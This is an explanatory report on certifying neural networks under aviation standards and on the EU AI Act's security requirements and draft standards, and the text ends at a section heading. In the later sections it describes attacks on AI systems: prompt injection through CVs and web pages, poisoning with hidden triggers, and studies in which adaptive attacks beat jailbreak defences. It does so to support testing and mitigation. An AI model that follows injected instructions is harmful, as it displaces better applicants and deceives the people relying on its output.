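An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has approved the design, including its software. The American regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the EU's is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Both approve commercial aircraft software mainly under a document called DO-178C. According to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), DO-178C covers all of software development, from planning to verification. RTCA, an American standards body, publishes it jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE.

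DO-178C has five levels, from A (the most critical) to E. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* explains that a function's level depends on how severe its failure would be and on any protection elsewhere in the design.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Failures allowed per flight hour | Code that the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | Every statement, decision and condition |
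| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | No limit | No requirement |

The failure rates come from the rules for aircraft systems. For software, DO-178C relies on prescribed development work instead, as IEC 61508 does.

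### From requirements to tested code

Developers first write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They refine these into low-level requirements, detailed enough to code from directly, and then write the code. Every piece of code must trace back to a low-level requirement, and from there to a high-level one. The tests also come from the requirements. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* adds that engineers must check what the software does when equipment fails or an input is invalid.

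Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. If some code never ran, the developers have missed a test, missed a requirement or written code that shouldn't be there.

Coverage requirements get stricter at higher levels because weaker coverage can miss faults. Suppose a program must sound a warning if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below 500 feet, but the programmer has written "or" instead of "and". The faulty program passes a test with the gear up at 300 feet, and that one test runs every statement, which is enough coverage for level C. Level B also requires a test in which the warning does not sound, but the program passes that too if the tester chooses gear down at 2,000 feet.

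Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. The tester must therefore try the gear down at 300 feet and the gear up at 2,000 feet. The faulty program sounds the warning in both cases, which exposes the mistake.

At level D, developers don't have to write low-level requirements or measure structural coverage. They test the finished program against its high-level requirements.

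### Where the chain breaks

The code that runs a neural network is short and repetitive, and engineers can trace it to requirements fairly easily. But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, and nobody can write a low-level requirement that explains why a weight is 0.27 and not 0.31.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) reviews the DO-178C level C objectives for a system that uses neural networks. It concludes that the traceability problem makes it practically infeasible to identify "derived" requirements directly. These requirements arise during design and don't follow from a higher one, so they could introduce unintended behaviour. The paper also finds no relevant measure of how well tests cover the networks' low-level requirements. Its full title calls the system certifiable, but the analysis excludes structural coverage of the networks as unrepresentative.

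Code coverage is not a useful measure of testing for neural networks because almost every input runs the whole network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) that a single test can reach 100% coverage. A network with random weights would get the same score as a trained one, so full coverage is no evidence that the network can recognise a runway sign. It can't expose unintended behaviour either, since the same multiplications produce both right and wrong answers.

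EUROCAE and SAE International, a standards body for vehicle and aerospace engineers, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), compared existing standards with the way developers build learned components. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the report concluded that traditional methods don't provide enough confidence on their own. The FAA also says, on its *Technical Discipline* page, that assuring these systems can't rely on traditional design assurance.

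### Learning assurance

EASA's replacement is "learning assurance". In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA defines this as planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, work on new data and be robust. The evidence therefore shifts from the code to the data, the training and the tests of the trained model.

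Engineers traditionally draw development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to code, and the right side runs up from testing small parts to testing the whole system. Learning assurance adds a second V, which makes a W. The team specifies and collects data, trains a model and verifies it, then builds the model into aircraft software and verifies it again.

Some of EASA's numbered objectives show what this involves:

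| Objective | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| DM-07 and DM-08 | Define and check the quality of the data, including completeness and correct labels |
| LM-02 and LM-05 | Choose performance measures and test the model on independent data |
| LM-03 | Identify the training environment, and qualify it if the safety argument relies on it |
| LM-04 | Give a numerical limit on how much worse the model could do on new data |
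| LM-06 | Document every change between the trained and the deployed model, and show that none degrades its behaviour |

The limit in LM-04 is a generalisation bound. A simple one uses test data that the developers kept out of training. If the model makes a share *e* of errors on *n* independent examples, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate is at most:

*e* + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2*n*)

Suppose a network gets 2% of 10,000 test pictures wrong. With 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so the true error rate is at most 3.2%. Shrinking the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.5 million pictures.

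Like any test result, this bound holds only if the test pictures are representative. Developers can also calculate a bound from the training data, but they must then add a correction for the model's complexity. For large networks, the correction is often so big that the bound is useless. EASA therefore expects a mix of theory and extensive testing, and has supported a research project, MLEAP, on how to meet this objective in practice.

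The comparison in LM-06 is necessary because developers train a model on computers much more powerful than those on aircraft. Engineers may have to rewrite the model in another programming language or store its weights at lower precision. They can run the same inputs through both versions and compare the outputs, and for small networks they can prove a limit on how much the outputs differ. If they later change the onboard hardware, they must work out which objectives to meet again.

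EASA also wants engineers and pilots to get suitable explanations of what a system does. An engineer investigating an incident needs to know which inputs affected an output, while a pilot may need only a short reason in time to act on it. EASA accepts that it may not be possible to explain a "black box" system completely, and expects additional safety measures to deal with the remaining risk.

### The draft standard ED-324

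The joint committee is turning these ideas into a standard that both regulators could accept, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) sets out the draft as of August 2025.

Its basic unit is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. Developers assure the constituent as a whole. For the runway-sign detector that Pai described, the constituent might include the software that prepares the camera images, the network, and the rule that combines 12 images into one decision. This unit makes sense because the safety requirement applies to that decision, not to the network's output for one image.

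The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, in which developers train the model on labelled examples, and only models that don't keep learning in use. Engineers must still assess the hazards in the usual way, and they can't use the standard for functions they assign to level A or B.

The committee also left information security and human factors out of the first issue. A developer could therefore follow the standard without considering whether someone had tampered with the training data. EASA's concept paper has a section on security for learned components, so European applicants have some guidance. The committee approved a security subgroup in July 2025, but EUROCAE still listed the subgroup's report as a draft in late October 2026.

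Agreement has taken longer than the committee planned. An older EUROCAE page gave a target date of 31 December 2025 for the standard. SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. That August, the committee was planning a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In October, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases are scheduled for June 2027, so the first developers to use the standard may not have them.

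### The Recommended Cruise Level case

While the committee worked on the standard, the avionics company Collins Aerospace took a small neural network through the FAA's existing process. The network runs the Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best cruising altitude for an aircraft. It replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, and the function is at level D.

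Collins chose the function for its simplicity. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, told a conference panel that the aim was to test the certification path, not to offer a new capability. He described working directly with the FAA for more than a year (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Collins froze the model after training, so the same input always gives the same output.

The formal route was an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and an applicant agree how to handle something that existing rules don't cover well. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the evidence that Collins submitted in a white paper to start the process:

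- The design of the network, its intended use and its operational design domain.
- The training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training procedure, including the tools and settings.
- Test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for an advisory function.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording the agreement. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The network had to meet the usual level of rigour even though it was only one part of a larger program.

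Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that the project shows machine learning can be certified under existing processes. (Cofer works for Collins.) This slightly overstates the result, because the issue paper settles how an applicant can show compliance but does not approve a product. The function was also unusually easy to assure, because at level D, DO-178C doesn't call for the low-level requirements and structural coverage that cause the most trouble for neural networks.

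The network also imitated a conventional algorithm. Developers can run such an algorithm on any number of input combinations and use its outputs to train and test the network, so in effect they have the complete specification that a pedestrian detector lacks. The case is good evidence that a regulator will accept a neural network as a faster substitute for a known calculation, but much weaker evidence about networks that interpret camera images.

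### Standards first or applications first

EASA began with general guidance, publishing its first AI roadmap in 2020 and guidance for systems that assist people in 2021. The March 2024 paper added systems that work alongside people. EASA (2026) then opened a consultation, which closed on 12 August 2026, on a third issue of the guidance. This issue covers reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the person in charge may be remote or absent.

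EASA is also developing binding rules for AI and published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to EASA's summary, the proposed rules respond to the EU's AI Act, which applies to civil aviation mainly through the sector's own rules. The proposal sets general requirements for all areas of aviation, and a second proposal will adapt them to each area. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

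In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it is deliberately limiting how critical an AI system can be at first and banning learning in operation. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It argues that people must remain the only decision-makers and that regulators shouldn't allow AI systems even limited authority in safety-critical settings.

The FAA began later than EASA and more gradually. It hired a chief scientific adviser for AI in June 2022 and released its roadmap in August 2024 (FAA, 2024). Under the roadmap, the agency will use existing processes wherever they work, start with less critical functions such as level D advice, and develop methods from real projects. Drones and cargo flights can serve as early testing grounds. Like EASA, the FAA will initially approve only models that don't change after deployment.

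EASA worries that ED-324 will not be ready in time to support its new rules, and the repeated delays suggest that this concern was justified. The FAA objects that the draft focuses on how developers build a model, when the evidence should be about the system they deploy. It has told the industry to write requirements for six characteristics of each system. The examples below are illustrative.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for a cruise-altitude network |
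|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | Within 100 feet of the conventional calculation |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its design domain | No recommendation if the aircraft's weight is out of range |
| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes predictions | An average error of at most 50 feet on new flights |
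| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good the outputs are | 95% confidence that an error is below 200 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | At most 100 feet for each degree of air temperature |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover every valid input | Heavy aircraft in hot air as well as light ones in cold air |

The FAA has a point, but results alone aren't enough either, because an assessor can't tell whether the test data were representative without examining how the team collected them. The two kinds of evidence are complementary, and a developer seeking approval in the United States and Europe may need to supply both.

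EASA's approach lets developers see early what they will have to show, though some objectives may prove impractical once developers try to meet them. The FAA tests its methods on a real product, but it writes each issue paper for a particular project, so the next applicant may have to negotiate again. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest that regulators publish more detailed papers for common uses.

The difference is smaller in practice than in name. EASA also handles early applications case by case, through special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025, and CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites a later EASA estimate of early 2026 for a traffic detection system.

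If the regulators' requirements continue to differ, manufacturers will have to certify the same system twice, which could make some uses too expensive. AIA, the American aerospace industry's trade association, wants each regulator to recognise the others' safety findings. An agreement between the United States and the EU already provides a way to do this.

### Whether the ceiling is proportionate

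EASA and the joint committee both exclude assurance levels A and B for now. EASA cites limited operational experience and a lack of ways to meet the hardest objectives at those levels. Methods are even less mature for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, and EASA's concept paper allows only level D for it. The paper also forbids developers to lower the assurance level of items inside a constituent, although aircraft designers can sometimes do this for conventional parts when another part would protect against their failure.

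The limits in ED-324 and EASA's concept paper differ for air traffic control software, which has its own scales. ED-324 goes one step higher on them, so a developer could follow ED-324 for a ground system and still exceed what EASA was initially willing to accept.

The amount of testing each level would take supports a ceiling at about level C. Suppose 100 aircraft each carry a new component for ten hours a day without acting on its output. If the component alone had to meet the failure rate for its level, the failure-free rule gives these times at 95% confidence:

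| Level | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| D | 3,000 | 3 days |
| C | 300,000 | 10 months |
| B | 30 million | 82 years |
| A | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

Conventional software at levels A and B can't pass such a test either, but its developers can show that each piece of code meets a requirement. Learned components lack that evidence. A large, representative trial could partly make up for its absence at level C, but no practical trial could do so at level B.

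The ceiling is a cruder guide to how hard a function is to assure. A level D network that reads camera images may be much harder to check than a level B network with five inputs. Networks as small as those in ACAS Xu are now easy to verify, but the ceiling excludes them from level A and B functions regardless of what their developers can prove about them. The ceiling also has a safety drawback, because systems that prevent collisions tend to be critical, and some of them might work better with a learned component.

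A general exception for verified networks would need agreed rules on which properties developers must prove. Until those rules exist, excluding the most dangerous functions is reasonable and proportionate, because it limits the harm from mistakes in a method that few people have used while letting regulators gain experience with it.

EASA plans to revisit the limit as that experience accumulates. Years of advice from level D systems could show whether learning assurance catches mistakes, but they wouldn't demonstrate the failure rates that levels A and B require. Raising the limit will probably require proofs about the network or a conventional backup that keeps its failures from becoming dangerous. The FAA is already sponsoring research on systems above the current limit. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a report from GE Aerospace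 and its research partners, examines how to build the safety argument for a learned system at level A.

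## Security requirements specific to AI in European law and standards

The first issue of the aviation standard leaves out tampering, but the EU's AI Act legally requires "high-risk" systems to resist it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises the two ways a system can enter that category. It may be a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside check, such as a lift or a medical device, or its intended purpose may be on a list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The list includes software that screens job applicants' CVs. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

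According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, cars and trains, like aircraft, come under the Act mainly through their own sectors' laws. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to narrow the meaning of "safety component". The term now excludes AI intended only for convenience, user assistance or better performance, even inside a regulated product. In a lift, it therefore covers software that stops the doors closing on somebody but not software that shortens the wait.

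### The five paragraphs of Article 15

To see what Article 15 of the Act demands, suppose a company sells a tool that scores CVs from 0 to 100 and passes the best fifth to a recruiter. The company built it on a language model it downloaded, and retrains it every three months on recruiters' decisions. (The tool and all its figures are illustrative.)

Paragraph 1 requires the tool to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. It gives no figures for these levels. The tool must stay accurate as job titles change and new versions replace old ones, as well as give the same CV the same score each time.

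Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission, not the provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name), to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. In effect, legislators were conceding that there was not yet an agreed way to measure either for many of the systems they were regulating.

Article 15(3) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. The choice of metric matters because a tool that rejects every job applicant is 95% accurate if only 5% of them suit the job. Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, but the Act doesn't specify a unit for either.

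Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interacting with people or other systems. Providers can use backups and fail-safe plans, such as the fallbacks described earlier. If a system keeps learning in use, providers must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the system's future inputs.

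The CV tool's bias can grow through a feedback loop. Suppose 20% of equally good applicants have had a career break, but the tool slightly underrates them, so they make up only 16% of the shortlist. Recruiters hire from the shortlist, and the company retrains the tool on the people they hired. If each round cuts the group's share of the shortlist by another fifth, it falls to 12.8% and then to about 10%. This happens even though the recruiters treat everyone on the shortlist fairly, and the hiring records seem to confirm the tool's ratings.

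Paragraph 5, on security, requires systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Protection must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" and, where appropriate, address five problems that ordinary software doesn't have in the same form: data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Because the paragraph is about third parties, it doesn't cover an agent that exceeds its permissions without an attacker's help, which would fall under paragraphs 1 and 4.

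### When the requirements apply

The July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed these requirements. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, it took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply to listed uses such as CV screening. The rules will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The amendment's recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected.

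Mondaq reports that systems already in service on those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. (The position of public authorities is less clear.) A CV tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years. Its provider would also have a reason to delay a redesign, even one that made the tool harder to attack. Someone will have to decide whether quarterly retraining is a significant change, a problem much like deciding when an update invalidates old test results.

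### What ordinary software security misses

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for ordinary digital products. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* reports that several of the draft standards for it require modern cryptography, secure default settings, a list of software components and updates after sale. AI providers need these measures too, since an attacker who breaks into a server can replace the model.

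But the CV tool could have all of them and still rank a weak applicant first because of one sentence in the CV. The weakness is in what the model learned, so this can happen without a break-in and while the software runs exactly as its programmers intended.

prEN 18282, a draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI, deals with these remaining weaknesses. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's three official standards bodies, are developing it to support paragraph 5 of Article 15. It leaves conventional security to other standards, so a provider has to follow both. The definitions below come from the draft, and the examples are invented.

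| Problem | Definition | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker manipulates the data used to train a model, or data it looks up in use | Someone adds hundreds of lemons labelled "lime" to a public photo collection, and a fruit sorter trained on it confuses the two |
| Model poisoning | An attacker alters the model itself, its training process or a ready-made component | A free bird-recognition model identifies any bird beside a blue sticker as a penguin |
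| Evasion | An attacker chooses or alters an input to make the model behave wrongly | A faint pattern on a photo of a cat makes a classifier label it a toaster |
| Confidentiality attack | An attacker extracts or infers training data, model weights or hidden instructions | A user questions a recipe chatbot until it reveals the instructions its developer gave it |
| Model flaw | The model's design, settings or implementation contains a weakness that someone exploits | An essay marker rewards length, so a pupil pads an essay with song lyrics |
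| Prompt injection | An attacker gives a model instructions that conflict with its intended use | A gardening page tells any AI reading it to end with a joke about tomatoes, and a summarising assistant does |

Prompt injection is direct when the user types the instructions, and indirect when material the model reads contains them, as on the gardening page. Indirect injection is the greater concern for agents because the person who asked for the summary may never see the instructions.

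Unlike the other entries, a model flaw exists whether or not anyone attacks the system. In the older terminology of dependable computing, the flaw is a vulnerability, and the pupil who pads the essay introduces the external fault.

Model verification helps with only part of this list. A local robustness proof can rule out evasion through small changes to a particular picture. It does not protect against poisoning, since the bird model could be provably stable on every ordinary photograph and still classify birds beside blue stickers as penguins. Poisoned training data are also hard to find afterwards. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the third official body, notes that they are likely to be discovered after training, if at all.

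Article 15 doesn't list prompt injection, though the general duty to resist manipulation covers it. The draft gives each of the five listed problems its own set of measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. It covers threats to generative models, including prompt injection, in a single clause of about a page. That is little coverage for what is probably the most important weakness in a tool built on a language model.

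### From circumstances to acceptance criteria

The draft has no fixed list of protections for every system. Providers instead work through a chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before. Applied to the CV tool, it might look like this:

| Step | What the provider might record |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Anyone can submit a CV, and recruiters read only the best fifth. The assets to protect include the training data, the model weights and applicants' personal details |
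| Vulnerabilities | The model can mistake text in a CV for instructions. The provider can't inspect the data behind the model it downloaded |
| Threats | Applicants who want a better score, and a rival who wants to copy the tool |
| Risks | The likelihood and harm of each attack, and which risks the provider can accept |
| Measures | Ways to prevent attacks, detect them and limit the damage |
| Tests | Attempts to move weak CVs into the best fifth and to extract personal details |
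| Acceptance criteria | The highest success rate for attackers at which the tool still passes |

The provider has to document each step. This lets an assessor trace a missing protection back to the assumption behind it.

If the tool reads 10,000 CVs a year, 1% contain hidden instructions and half of these prompt injections succeed, fifty applicants would take shortlist places from fifty better ones. The provider may never notice, because the recruiter still receives a full shortlist.

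The draft's definition of risk could mislead a provider in this case. One of its notes, based on an information security standard, refers to attacks that "cause harm to an organization", but most of the harm here falls on applicants. The draft's introduction does mention harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, which the AI Act is meant to prevent. But a provider that counted only its own losses would treat copying by a rival as a serious threat and hidden instructions as a minor one.

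The five kinds of measure work at different points in an attack. To prevent hidden instructions from working, the provider could use a separate program to extract qualifications and dates from each CV, so that the model never receives free text. It could detect such instructions with a filter that flags sentences addressed to a machine, and respond by sending flagged CVs to a person. Resolving an attack might mean rescoring everyone in that round. To control the consequences, the recruiter could read a random sample of the low-scoring CVs, which would help the displaced applicants even if nobody detected the attack.

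Under prEN 18282, a provider can use alternative measures when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as it can justify them in the technical documentation. For example, a company that built its CV-screening tool on a downloaded language model can't check for poisoning in training data it has never seen. It might instead test the model for hidden triggers and prevent the tool from rejecting applicants automatically.

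This flexibility is necessary because a strict rule would exclude nearly every small company that builds on someone else's model. But it also lets the provider judge first what is reasonably attainable, and a provider can easily claim that something is too expensive. An authority that checks only whether a justification exists will miss inadequate justifications.

The provider also has to choose a pass mark, such as hidden instructions succeeding no more than 2% of the time. At that rate, about two applicants a year would lose their places instead of fifty. By the failure-free rule, 149 attempts without a success would support the claim that the system meets this mark, with 95% confidence.

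### Defences against attackers who adapt

That calculation is valid only if future attacks resemble the test attacks. But attackers choose their inputs, and competent attackers do so after learning how the defence works.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against attacks adapted to each one. The defences were meant to stop prompt injection and attempts to get round a model's safety training. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero, but the developers had mostly tried attacks that predated their defences.

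An attacker's persistence matters as well as their ability to adapt. In a public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their rules, and just over 60,000 (about 3.3%) succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have a 29% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 97% chance in 100. Attempts aren't independent and some agents were stronger than others, but the competition's results were similar, with nearly all the agents breaking most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

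These results show that a low success rate for a fixed set of old attacks is very weak evidence of security, particularly since one successful applicant can post the trick online for everyone else. They don't predict how often attacks on a CV tool will succeed, because the attackers were skilled or highly motivated and the typical job applicant is neither.

An acceptance criterion such as "attacks succeed less than 2% of the time" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how much the testers know, how many attempts they get and what counts as a success. A better version for the CV tool would be: "Testers who know the defences and have 100 attempts per CV can move at most 2% of weak CVs into the best fifth." The same defence could pass the first criterion and fail the second badly. These details fit under the draft's separate headings for adversarial test design, assumptions about attackers'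 knowledge and acceptance criteria.

If no available defence can pass the stricter test, the provider shouldn't weaken the test. It can reduce the effect of a successful attack, as with the random sample of low-scoring CVs, or keep untrusted text away from the model. The criterion can then be a limit on the number of applicants harmed, which the provider can meet even if the model remains easy to fool.

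Test results also go out of date, because a new attack can make a system less secure even if its code has not changed. Providers therefore need to repeat the tests when attackers' methods improve as well as when they retrain the model.

### ETSI's baseline for every AI system

ETSI's standard EN 304 223 began as a voluntary code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. ETSI issued a version as a technical specification that April and adopted it as a European standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

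The standard contains 13 principles across five phases of a system's life. It applies to AI systems generally, except those that academics build only for research and will not deploy.

| Phase | Principles | One of the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4 | Give the system only the permissions on other systems that it needs |
| Secure development | 5–9 | Release a cryptographic hash for each model component supplied to others |
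| Secure deployment | 10 | Tell users about the system's limitations and the ways it could fail |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12 | Keep a log of what the system and its users do |
| Secure end of life | 13 | Securely delete data and configuration details when retiring the system |

Most of these are easy to check. A cryptographic hash, for example, is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A customer can compare hashes to find out whether someone swapped the model during delivery, but not whether someone poisoned it before the developer calculated the hash.

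ETSI also divides the work among developers, the "system operators" who deploy a model, and the "data custodians" who control its data. This suits supply chains such as the CV tool's, in which one company trained the language model, another adapted it and an employer uses it. Operators must tell users before updating a model, which partly addresses the earlier complaint about unannounced changes. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again.

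A baseline gives a small company a list of things to do without first having to analyse every threat. It is also the better starting point when little is known about the risks. But a photo-tagging app and a tool that decides who gets a job interview must meet much the same requirements, and meeting them doesn't show that the interview tool is secure enough. To show that, its provider needs something like the risk analysis in prEN 18282, ideally with ETSI's requirements as a minimum.

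The two approaches overlap. The ETSI standard also requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage risks, and it calls for "proportionate" protection of confidential model weights. It requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks but sets no threshold for passing. When operators decide which risks to address, they can consider cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance". That tolerance is a poor guide when the people at risk are job applicants, who have no say in the decision.

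### Presumption of conformity

Following either document is voluntary, but a system that complies with a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers. A European standard becomes harmonised when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the burden is then on public authorities to disprove conformity. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the requirements in the Act.

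This could decide a dispute if an authority suspected that the CV company's tool was too easy to manipulate. The company would have to persuade the authority that its own choice of tests and pass marks was appropriate, unless it could show that it had followed a harmonised standard. In that case, the authority would have to prove that the tool broke the law anyway. A weak standard would therefore do more harm than having none, because it would protect weak systems from challenge.

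One standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, has become applicable as a harmonised standard. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (December 2026) reports that it was the first to be cited and that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act.

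Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for matters such as testing, record-keeping and monitoring after sale. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls EN 18286, the standard for these systems, "a fundamental step towards regulatory compliance". The standard is useful because a company without such procedures will struggle to meet any of the other requirements. But a provider with excellent procedures can still have a tool that follows hidden instructions in the material it reads, and EN 18286 gives no presumption that the tool meets Article 15.

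The standards for Article 15 are further behind. On 7 May 2026, CEN and CENELEC opened prEN 18282, the draft on cybersecurity, to public enquiry, in which national bodies and their members comment on a draft. A catalogue entry from that summer lists it as not harmonised and gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. A 2025 Council of the EU overview of standards under development lists cybersecurity alongside a separate "trustworthiness framework", which covers accuracy and robustness. Since EN 18286 was the first standard cited, nobody had a presumption of conformity with any part of Article 15 when it took effect in October.

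Publication alone won't give a standard a presumption of conformity. The European Commission will first review each standard against the Act and submit it for citation only if it accurately reflects the legal requirements. EN 18286 applied about three months after its adoption. At that pace, a cybersecurity standard published in January 2027 could give a presumption of conformity by spring, more than seven months before the rules apply to CV tools. Any serious disagreement over the draft would use up much of that time.

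### Whether "appropriate" is too vague

*Making digital regulation work* (2025), an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes the legal requirements as "deliberately abstract" and explains that technical standards are supposed to make them more prescriptive. EU product law has worked this way for decades, with legislation setting the essential requirements and experts writing the standards that contain the details.

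The CV company's position shows why people complain about the requirement. Until a standard exists, the company can't know whether a 2% success rate for attackers is low enough, and an authority in one country might accept the figure while another rejects it. A cautious company may spend too much or stay out of the market, while a reckless one can claim that almost anything is appropriate until somebody proves otherwise.

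Standards may not solve this problem. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, argues in *What happened* that the regulator is asking for standards in areas that have no state of the art. The evaluations of adaptive attacks support him on prompt injection. A committee can't specify a level of protection that experts don't know how to achieve, and a level they can achieve may be too low.

Supporters of general wording reply that a fixed threshold would soon be out of date, and their argument is strong in the case of security. If legislators had required defences to block 99% of a standard set of attacks, several defences that later failed would probably have passed. Providers would also have trained their models to resist that particular set, and legislators would have had to amend the Act to change the figure.

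The same reply is less convincing for accuracy and other kinds of reliability. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours and the failure rates in IEC 61508 have lasted for decades. They limit how often harm may occur, whatever technology causes it. Regulators could set similar limits for narrow uses, such as how often a medical device may miss a dangerous heart rhythm. They can't set one limit for the whole high-risk category, because a tolerable error rate for a toy is of no use for a heart monitor. They also can't easily set limits for attacks, which have no stable rate.

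Leaving the figures to standards also causes delays. The European Commission first requested AI standards on 22 May 2023, according to its later request, and the first cited standard took effect almost three years and five months later. Smith points out that standards for medical devices and for the security of radio equipment were also late. If revising a standard takes nearly as long, it will be out of date almost as often as a threshold in the law.

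Relying on standards also moves important decisions to committees that few people watch. Whoever sets the acceptance criteria for CV-screening tools partly decides how much unfairness applicants must put up with, and people usually have to pay to read the resulting standards. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make this process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026).

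The law can reasonably require "appropriate" security, provided that the supporting standard is more specific. According to its scope, prEN 18282 will provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure achieves its goal. But a criterion can be objective without containing a number, and if it required only that the provider had carried out adversarial testing, "appropriate" would remain as vague as before.

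A standard could avoid both problems by specifying how to measure security without setting a required level. Every provider of CV tools could report, for instance, how often testers who know the defences succeed within 100 attempts. Buyers could compare tools, authorities could investigate those that did much worse than the rest, and the level that counted as appropriate would rise as defences improved. Under Article 15(2), the Commission must already encourage this kind of measurement for accuracy and robustness. Extending it to security would be harder, because the results depend on the testers' skill, and a provider that hired poor testers would get a better score.

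## Methods for matching security to potential harm

European law requires "appropriate" security without stating how much that is, so organisations need a way to work it out. The simplest rule is to protect every system equally, but this wastes money on some systems and leaves others exposed. Suppose a hospital has $1 million a year to protect ten AI systems. Nine do minor jobs such as planning canteen menus, and the worst attack on any of them would cost $20,000. The tenth is a triage tool that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. An equal split gives each system $100,000, which is five times the worst possible loss for each minor system and perhaps far too little for the one that could get somebody killed. (The figures and ratings for all the invented systems in this section are illustrative.)

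US federal agencies must provide "adequate security", officially defined as security "commensurate with the risk and the magnitude of harm" that could result from a breach. The definition doesn't explain how to measure risk or harm, and there are several competing methods.

### Grading by impact

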